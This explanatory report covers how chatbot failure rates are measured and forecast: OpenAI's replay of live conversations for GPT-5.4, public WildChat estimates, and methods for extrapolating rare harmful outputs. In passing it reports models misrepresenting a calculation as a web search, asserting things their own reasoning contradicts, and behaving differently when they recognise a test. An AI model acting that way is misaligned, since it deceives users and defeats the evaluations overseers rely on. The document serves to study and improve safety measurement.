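GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7 per cent of the difficult prompts about hate, about 146 times its live rate of 0.039 per cent. The test rate is much higher mainly because OpenAI built the test around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, as it did for its 2025 tests on mental health. If conversations this difficult made up about 0.7 per cent of live traffic, and GPT-5.4 never produced hateful content in the rest, failing on 5.7 per cent of them would result in the overall live rate.

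The test rate is about 60 times the live rate for sexual content, 350 times for self-harm and over 1,200 times for graphic violence, so no single factor can convert test rates into live rates.

The test made GPT-5.4 look safer than it was in two categories. The model failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing or extremism, but in live use it failed 11.4 and 4.6 times per 100,000 responses, respectively. Users must have asked for things in ways the test did not cover. All recent models had perfect scores on the extremism prompts, so OpenAI could not have used this test to predict the roughly fivefold rise in the live rate for extremism.

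OpenAI tests emotional reliance and mental health with simulated users instead of replaying past conversations. The simulated conversations are long and change with the model's responses. On each test, 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's responses broke the rules. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on both tests, but in both categories a larger share of its responses broke the rules in live use.

Test scores can also change because of the grading. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 failed 16.3 per cent of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the same model's failure rate at 1.0 per cent, with a warning not to compare scores from different cards because graders, policies and datasets change. When GPT-5.5 appeared to fail 13.2 per cent of the prompts on hate, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such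 translation.

Tests can also mislead because a model may behave better when it recognises one. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of live conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. Replay therefore has a clear advantage over invented scenarios, though probably a smaller one over OpenAI's difficult prompts, which also come from real conversations.

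### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first checked whether the forecasts predicted the right direction of change from one model to the next. Thirteen changes by a factor of at least 1.5 were in categories that the difficult prompts also covered. The replay predicted the right direction for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for 7.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where perfect scores predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven, a much smaller advantage for the replay. Only four of the 13 changes were from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The other nine involved earlier releases, for which the live results already existed when the researchers ran the replays. If small changes count too, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

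The forecasts were usually about the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about ten times larger.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The live rate for emotional reliance, which matters more to users, was also three times its forecast.

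#### Where the errors came from

Forecasts can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay doesn't accurately reproduce the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own live conversations. If the replay were perfect, its failure rate would differ from the live rate only by chance.

Most of the largest errors already appeared in this comparison. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product. They have since fixed this mismatch.

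Replay is also harder when a chatbot uses tools. A web search may return different results a month later, and an unreleased model could do real damage if allowed to edit files or send messages. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools' outputs. A second model then tried to tell the simulated session from the real one. At first it was wrong only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool outputs, the second model's error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

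#### A simpler forecast did as well

The replay also had to compete with a forecast that costs almost nothing, namely that the new model will fail exactly as often as the previous one. For each category, Williams and colleagues scored both forecasts with a standard formula:

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of live responses and K is the number that failed. A lower loss is better, and confident but wrong forecasts have a high loss. The replay had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the experiment found no overall gain.

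A few common failures largely determine this average. For responses that present something as true when the model's own reasoning contradicts it, the replay forecast was 127 per 100,000, while GPT-5.2's rate was 268 and GPT-5.4's live rate was 322. Without this category, the replay would have had the lower average loss.

Replay worked better where rates changed a lot. In 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the new model's rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did, but this was true in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most in deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will have them.

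Before the live rates were known, a reader of the forecasts could only have looked for large predicted changes. In eight categories, the final forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rates by a factor of at least 1.5. The live rate moved in the predicted direction in five of these and in the opposite direction in three, including calculator hacking. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because Williams and colleagues predict directions by comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that faults common to both cancel out.

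Even if a forecast correctly predicted a rise in the failure rate, that would not show that the new model was worse, because failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. The largest changes, however, occurred between models. The researchers concluded that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

### What the researchers registered, and what they changed

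Williams and colleagues preregistered their study, which means that they recorded the forecasts and the planned analysis publicly before looking at the results. This makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever analysis flatters their method. The record shows three versions:

| Version | Closer than the previous model's rate | Chance of a result this good without a real advantage | Closer than the difficult prompts | Chance of a result this good without a real advantage |
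|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, first forecasts | 11 of 20 | 64 per cent | 7 of 9 | 13 per cent |
| 20 April, revised forecasts | 12 of 20 | 20 per cent | 8 of 9 | 0.6 per cent |
| Final, errors corrected | 11 of 20 | 66 per cent | 6 of 9 | 4.7 per cent |

The researchers revised their forecasts in April, after GPT-5.4's release, because they had made the replay more realistic. They did not change the categories, the measurement dates or the statistical tests. They state that nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April. If so, they revised the forecasts without knowing the outcome, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the team had seen.

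Williams and colleagues corrected two errors. A programming mistake had made the difficult prompts look less accurate, and the mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts had made the previous model's rate look like a terrible forecast. Correcting the typo turned the replay's small average advantage over that simple forecast into a small disadvantage. The replay still beat the difficult prompts, but the researchers write that this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

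Only the forecasts in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 system card, dated 5 March, were public at release. Ten of the 11 were lower than the live rates OpenAI later reported. For sexual content, the forecast was 47 per 100,000 and the live rate was 110. For emotional reliance, the forecast was about 10 and the live rate was 32. OpenAI had expected the forecasts to be higher than the live rates, because the replay left out safeguards that block some bad responses in the live product.

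A change in measurement may explain part of this. The card gives GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content as about 60 per 100,000, while the later paper gives 89 for the same model. Still, in almost every category, anyone relying on the card would have expected GPT-5.4 to be safer than it turned out to be.

#### The next models

OpenAI was still using the method in July 2026, when it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of responses. It also forecast about 40 per cent fewer bad responses about mental health. Only these two changes passed its statistical test. The test was lenient, because about one in ten categories without a real change would pass by chance.

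OpenAI also reported that its improved replay was off by a median factor of 1.2. That figure comes from comparing a replay of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's own live conversations, so it leaves out the errors that arise when users bring different conversations to a new model.

OpenAI never fairly checked the forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay so much in the meantime that the live rates were no longer comparable. It promised to make such checks a priority for future cards. The replayed rate of bad mental health responses was about 0.03 per cent for GPT-5.5, roughly six times GPT-5.4's live rate. Without a check that uses one method throughout, readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from the model and how much from the measurement.

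### Failures that nobody had thought to count

The 20 categories cover only failures OpenAI already knew about, so Williams and colleagues also ran their automated audit on GPT-5.4's live conversations. They found no new type of misbehaviour, and from this they derived an upper limit on how common an unnoticed type could be.

They assume that the audit will always notice a type that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They also assume that there are at most ten unknown types, and they accept a 5 per cent risk of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5 per cent for each. The question is then how common a type must be for it to have only a 0.5 per cent chance of turning up fewer than ten times. The answer is an expected count of 20:

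20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 0.00003, or about 0.003 per cent

If all the assumptions hold, any new type of misbehaviour occurs in fewer than about 3 responses per 100,000. On a service that gives 100 million responses a day, that would still allow nearly 3,000 a day.

The first assumption is the weakest. Ten similar responses among 700,000 are easy to miss, particularly if each looks acceptable by itself. If the audit reliably detected a type only after 100 occurrences, the limit would rise to about 0.018 per cent, above Snap's 0.01 per cent. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they ran the check in hindsight.

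The audit also looked only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, so the limit does not apply to new kinds of harmful content. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure known failures that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so those require other methods.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations.

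The estimates are surprisingly accurate on average for conversations two to three years old, but some are far off. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) analysed five OpenAI models and found that 95 per cent of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. An estimate of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a live rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That is too imprecise to confirm a company's claim of 0.01 per cent (10 per 100,000), but it could cast serious doubt on the claim if the true rate were 1 per cent.

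WildChat is also weaker for deciding which of two models is safer. Judgments based on it were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. Harm that builds up over a long conversation will rarely appear in them. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid the most sensitive subjects. The estimates were least accurate for failures connected with tools and longer tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

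OpenAI's graders use a model's chain of thought to detect deception, but outsiders usually can't see that either. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the deception categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Replaying conversations appeals to outsiders mainly because they can give the same conversations to different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four companies. Because each company has its own content rules, they had GPT-5.4 flag any response it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models were also compared using Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, and the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured other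 OpenAI models, although using another OpenAI model as the judge gave nearly the same order.

A replay of this kind tests a model, while a company's published rate usually describes a product. To check My AI, an outsider would need to send the WildChat openings to My AI itself, with Snap's instructions and filters in place, not just to the OpenAI model behind it. Snapchat's users may also ask about very different things than WildChat's users do. OpenAI could measure the error in the WildChat estimates because it had its own live rates to compare them with. For any other chatbot, only the company that runs it can make that comparison.

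## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

Some failures matter even at rates far below one in 200,000 messages, the limit OpenAI gives for its replay method. On a service that produces 100 million responses a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million responses happens about ten times a day.

Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations and the company examines a random million. The chance that the sample contains even one case is

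1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 per cent. In more than nine samples out of ten, then, the company finds nothing, and by the rule of three it can say only that the rate is below 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. In most of the other samples it finds exactly one case and estimates a rate of one in a million, ten times too high. It would need 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure once. OpenAI's whole replay study used 1.3 million.

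To get further, it helps to ask why a failure is rare. Call everything the chatbot has in front of it when it writes, including the earlier conversation, the prompt. Then

failure rate = average, over all prompts, of the probability of a bad response to that prompt

A rate of one in ten million could mean that one prompt in ten million always gets a bad response, or that every prompt has a one-in-ten-million chance of getting one. The company has to find the rare prompts in the first case, while in the second it can test almost any prompt but needs a way to produce bad responses that takes less computation than asking ten million times. Real failures fall somewhere between these two cases.

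### Searching for the dangerous conversations

A company can look for rare prompts by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as YouTube and Pinterest do with videos and posts. OpenAI has a tool for choosing which conversations to examine, called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). In *Meet LASER*, OpenAI says the tool combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation".

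An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A logistic classifier multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

The classifier takes so little computing that a company could use it to score every stored conversation. The word "recursively" suggests a loop in which a reasoning model labels a batch of conversations, the classifier trains on those labels, and its new scores determine which conversations are labeled next.

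In an invented example, a service has a billion conversations, 100 of which contain a certain failure, and 80 of those 100 are among the million highest-scoring conversations. By reading that million, the company finds 80 failures, while a random million would contain 0.1 on average. As with any weighted sample, the low-risk group limits how precise the estimate can be. Even if the company reads a random million of the other 999 million conversations and finds no failures, that group could still contain up to about 3,000, so the company can say only that the total is between 80 and about 3,080.

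The lower figure is reliable, and finding 80 real cases helps anyone trying to fix the chatbot. A low upper figure depends on the classifier giving high scores to nearly all the failures, which is hard to check because failures are so rare. A loop can make this worse, because the classifier learns from failures the company has already found and so tends to find similar ones, unless the company keeps adding conversations chosen at random. To estimate a rate from such a loop, the company must also record each conversation's chance of selection in every round.

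Pinterest uses weighted sampling on live traffic, though it samples posts rather than chats. Its simulations found little bias, but they covered violations that occur at a rate of 0.5%, which is 50,000 times as common as one in ten million.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The same prompt can get different responses, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues call a prompt's probability of getting a bad response its elicitation probability. A prompt that gets an acceptable response in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred during the test.

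They look only at the most dangerous prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that just one prompt in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 prompts can measure Q(100) fairly well and Q(1,000) roughly, but a service that receives a million prompts needs Q(1,000,000). The method extrapolates to it in four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
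2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
3. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a.
4. Convert the score back into a probability: Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. In practice this means that each tenfold increase in n shrinks the logarithm of Q(n) by the same proportion. In this invented example, the test supplies the first two rows and the formula supplies the rest:

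| One prompt in | has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 780 |

If the second row had been 1 in 50,000, the last would be about 1 in 180. A twofold error in the test becomes a more than fourfold error in the last row.

To get the chance of at least one failure among n prompts, Jones and colleagues combine the elicitation probabilities:

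chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one rule-breaking response can be high even when no single prompt is very likely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, the overall chance is 63 per cent.

#### How far off the forecasts were

The main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their two base models.

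The extrapolation was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The extrapolation came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, so the method usually works fairly well but is sometimes useless. Its forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the bell curve. This matters because a forecast that is too low makes failures seem rarer than they are.

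Jones and colleagues used 1,000 requests to forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000, and were off by a factor of about 20. They also tried a less hostile setting, with 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave a model a role such as sales or medical assistant. They forecast how often such instructions would lead the model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions, and were off by a factor of about 11.

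In the main test, the model failed if it produced one fixed sentence of instructions. Researchers can calculate the probability of a given sentence without sampling thousands of responses, but a model could give the same help in many other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any sampled response containing a telltale keyword as a failure, and its forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But that test sampled 100 to 500 responses per request, so it could hardly detect failure probabilities below 1 in 500 and mostly covered much easier cases.

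None of this work used live traffic. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, and they never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 to a billion means extrapolating a millionfold from a line fitted to ten points. In a related experiment, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

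The assumption of a smooth tail also seems less likely to hold for real conversations than for 100,000 variations on one request. A few users, like the Ash user who had invented a code for self-harm, may write something unlike anything in the test. If the chatbot nearly always failed on such messages, testers could not tell from its responses to the other prompts.

### Making the bad responses common

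Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier posed the problem in its simplest form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed small language models random inputs from precisely defined sources and tried to estimate how often a model's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular rare one. The true probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran the project, says it hopes such estimates could help prevent the worst behaviour of AI systems, including models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

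Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling makes the rare inputs more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Activation extrapolation studies the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs and infers how often they would reach the values that produce the rare token. Importance sampling did better on average. But according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), it often fails to find any input that triggers the rarest tokens, and its estimate is then zero. It also needs the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for the messages people type to a chatbot.

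*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) avoids that difficulty by keeping the prompt fixed and applying importance sampling to the responses. The correction is easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write.

They first make an unsafe version of the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers average the activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, take the difference, and add a multiple of it while the model writes. This is called activation steering, and it makes harmful responses much more frequent. The researchers then collect responses from the steered model and give each harmful one a weight:

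weight = probability of the response under the original model ÷ its probability under the steered model

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of responses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 steered responses are harmful, and the steered model was 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. Each then has a weight of 1/2,000, so the weights add up to 0.1, and the original model's estimated probability of a harmful response is 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000.

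The estimate is poor if the steered model differs too much from the original, because a few responses with huge weights determine the result. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word choices, or have the steered model write only the opening and the original model write the rest. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings.

#### What repeated asking brings out

To show that the problem is real, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. They compared each model's single most likely response with 10,000 sampled ones:

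| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 per cent | 74.0 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 per cent | 63.9 per cent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 per cent | 27.1 per cent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 per cent | 17.9 per cent |

A test with one response per request would make the second and third models look equally safe and would miss most of the requests that can produce a rule-breaking response.

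Importance sampling used 1,000 steered responses per request, and its estimates mostly agreed with the rates found in the 10,000 ordinary responses. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It also worked on prompts that invited flattery or made-up facts, and its advantage was largest where failures were rarest.

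But the comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 ordinary responses included no harmful ones. A company would most want estimates for those requests. For one request, the method put Phi-4's probability of a harmful response at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by repeating the request. For the same request, it gave Qwen2.5-7B a probability of zero, which means only that it counted no harmful responses from the steered model. If the original model can fail in a way that the steered model rarely does, the estimate will probably be too low, and the results will not reveal the error.

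The grader's false alarms also limit how low a failure rate can be measured. If the grader wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless responses, it can't be used to estimate a rate of one in ten million. Comparing the results with ordinary sampling can't reveal this problem, because the same grader labelled both sets of responses.

#### From one prompt to a service

Small changes in wording changed the estimates greatly. Angell and colleagues took 309 of the requests and had another model reword each one 25 times, without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful response. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the worst rewording. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot will respond to everyone who asks for the same thing in different words.

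Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the rewordings to forecast the highest probability among the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. They split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts, which makes the task easier than forecasting for new subjects.

The paper does not test the method on live traffic. Its experiments used single messages and models that do not reason before they answer, and it suggests simulating ordinary users' prompts as a next step. The method also needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial chatbot. The company has them and could apply the method to its own logs. That would work well if many conversations each carried a small risk of failure. If the risk came from one conversation in ten million, a sample of a million would probably miss it,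 and steering the model on the other conversations would not help.

### Undefined failures and new uses

Each of these methods needs a rule that sorts responses into bad and acceptable. LASER's classifier learns from labels, Jones and colleagues count a behaviour they have specified, and Angell and colleagues need both a grader and examples of unsafe text for the steering. A kind of failure that nobody has defined counts as acceptable in all three, however often it occurs. For instance, OpenAI could not have used any of these methods to estimate the rate of calculator hacking before it had noticed the behaviour. OpenAI's automated audit for new kinds of misbehaviour searches an ordinary sample, so it will usually miss the rarest kinds.

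The methods also need prompts that resemble future ones. If a company first lets users upload photographs next month, this month's logs contain no conversations with uploaded photographs, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. OpenAI warns that past traffic may stop being representative after a product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season. Users may also deliberately try new approaches once the old ones fail, and Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate their forecasts remain when this happens. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that a central research question is how well any such measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations.

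A company can instead invent new situations and attack its own chatbot, and OpenAI now has AI agents do this. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others by testing the wrong situations. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but doesn't measure how often users will encounter it.

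## How a rate of 0.01 per cent can contain serious failures

Even if sampling and grading introduce no errors and a chatbot really does break the rules in only 0.01 per cent of responses, it could still be failing many people, or a few people very badly. The percentage leaves out how many responses there are, who gets the bad ones, how bad they are, and how often the chatbot faces situations where it could do real damage.

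### A small share of a very large number

Snap said that by 11 June 2023, over 150 million people had sent My AI more than 10 billion messages. If each message got one response and 0.01 per cent of responses were non-conforming, My AI wrote about 1 million non-conforming responses in fifteen weeks. At 0.5 per cent, the rate implied by Snap's second figure, it wrote about 50 million. Snap published both rates before the general public had used My AI, so the rate for later messages may have been different.

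Most of those messages came after the general release. In mid-April, subscribers were sending nearly 2 million a day, so a rate of 0.01 per cent means about 200 bad responses a day. Between the release and 11 June, My AI received an average of roughly 190 million messages a day, which means about 19,000 bad responses a day at the same rate. Snap would have had to cut the rate by a factor of nearly 100 in under two months to keep the number at 200 a day.

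The risk in each response would have stayed the same for a single user, so the parent of one teenager has little reason to care about the total. But 19,000 a day is a different problem from 200 for a regulator or a crisis line, which has to deal with all the consequences at once.

Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* (2025), citing CNBC, says that ChatGPT users were sending over 3 billion messages a day when it had about 700 million weekly users. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, that would mean 300,000 bad responses a day, or about 110 million a year. ChatGPT's real rate may well be higher, since GPT-5.4 Thinking produced disallowed content in at least 0.11 per cent of its responses in March 2026. If all of ChatGPT failed that often, it would produce 3.3 million bad responses a day.

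A small percentage of users can also be a large number of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its chief executive said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites both figures, which together imply 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent was 0.15 per cent, or 1.2 million people a week. These totals estimate how many users showed such signs, not how many chatbot responses failed.

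OpenAI gave the percentages without saying how many people they represented, and put its reduction in poor responses in the post's subtitle. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, on AI companies' tendency to publish what reflects well on them. But OpenAI did publish the uncomfortable percentages, and anyone who knew the number of users could calculate how many people were affected.

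The head counts also rise as the service gains users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and over a billion by late September, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. If the shares have stayed the same, the figure of 560,000 has risen to at least 700,000, an increase that requires no change in ChatGPT or in the health of its average user.

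### Many responses to the same person

A person who uses a chatbot every day has many chances to meet a failure. If each response fails with probability p, independently of the others, then over n responses

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a rate of 0.01 per cent, someone who receives 1,000 responses has about a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of getting at least one that breaks the rules. The chance is about 1 per cent for 100 responses and 63 per cent for 10,000.

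ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending 3 billion messages a day, an average of about 30 messages per user each week. At that pace, a user would receive 1,000 responses in about eight months. Someone who sends ten times as many messages would receive 1,000 responses in less than a month and, at a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one failure over a year.

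People also tend to use ChatGPT more over time. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), a sample of adults sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Unless the failure rate fell by at least a third over those six months, these users would encounter more failures per week at the end than at the start.

#### Heavy users

An average does not show how unequally people use a chatbot. In the university courses described in *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024), 214 students used a chatbot, and 18 of them wrote over half of the messages. The two most active students each wrote more than 400, while most students wrote fewer than ten.

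*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which the time 981 participants spent with ChatGPT also varied widely. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but the lightest user spent about 1 minute and the heaviest nearly 28. The researchers told participants how to use the chatbot, so differences in ordinary life may be larger.

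Suppose 1,000 people receive a million responses between them, of which 100 are bad. If everyone receives 1,000 responses, about 95 people will receive at least one bad response. If 80 people receive half of all the responses, roughly as in the university courses, the number falls to about 86. But those 86 include about 37 of the 80 heavy users, or nearly half of them, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else.

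#### Failures that come together

Failures in live traffic are unlikely to be independent. A user who asks for help with self-harm once may ask again, and a chatbot that has already given bad advice has that advice in front of it when it writes the next response. This changes how many people a given rate affects. In the following invented example, a million people receive 1,000 responses each, in conversations of ten responses, and 100,000 of the billion responses are bad:

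| How the failures fall | People who meet at least one | Bad responses for each |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | about 95,000 | usually 1 |
| In whole conversations | about 10,000 | usually 10 |
| Always to the same people | 100 | 1,000 |

If every response in a bad conversation is a failure, a person's chance of meeting a failure falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on the kind of failure. If the chatbot repeats rude words, it is better to annoy 10,000 people than 95,000. If it confirms a paranoid belief, ten confirmations in a row could do far more harm to one person than one confirmation each would do to ten people.

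A company could avoid some of this guesswork by counting the conversations or users with at least one failure, but long conversations and frequent users give the grader more chances to flag something wrongly. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched conversations for emotional cues such as loneliness or pet names. One version of their software marked a whole conversation if any message triggered a classifier. They note that this can bias the results towards false positives in long conversations, and they ran a further analysis to adjust for it. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, it will flag about 1 per cent of harmless conversations with ten messages and 9.5 per cent of those with a hundred.

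### Failures concentrated in a small group

A low average is compatible with a high rate for some users. Suppose a group receives 1 per cent of all responses and meets failures in 1 per cent of them, while nobody else meets any. The overall rate is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

A user in the group who receives 100 responses has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one failure. People outside the group could use the chatbot for years without seeing any, and would find complaints about the chatbot hard to believe.

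An outsider who knows the overall rate and the group's share of responses can calculate the highest rate the group could possibly have, by dividing the first by the second. For an overall rate of 0.01 per cent:

| Group's share of all responses | Highest possible failure rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 35.5 per cent | 0.028 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 100 per cent |

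The top row shows the share of My AI's daily UK users who were aged 13 to 17 in the weeks before the general release. If teenagers received the same share of all My AI's responses, and if Snap's first figure was correct, their failure rate was at most 0.028 per cent. This offers some reassurance, because a group that receives a third of the responses can't have a high failure rate without raising the overall rate.

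But parents whose 13-year-old is talking to My AI about meeting an adult are worried about a much smaller group of responses. If such conversations produced one in every 10,000 of My AI's responses, all of those could have broken the rules without exceeding the published rate of 0.01 per cent.

OpenAI's published usage data for ChatGPT leave out users under 18, so they don't help with this calculation. Williams and colleagues give their failure rates for all eligible users together, so a reader can't separate out minors from their figures either.

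People in crisis are an even smaller group. OpenAI estimated that 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which puts these messages in the bottom row of the table. A chatbot that responded badly to all of them and perfectly to every other message would have an overall failure rate of 0.01 per cent. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT did this badly, but a company could not disprove it by publishing that rate.

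Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the strongest emotional cues. They conclude that researchers should study specific groups of users as well as the whole platform. They deliberately included unusually heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, and emotional cues are not failures, so the finding shows only where some kinds of failure would have more opportunities to occur.

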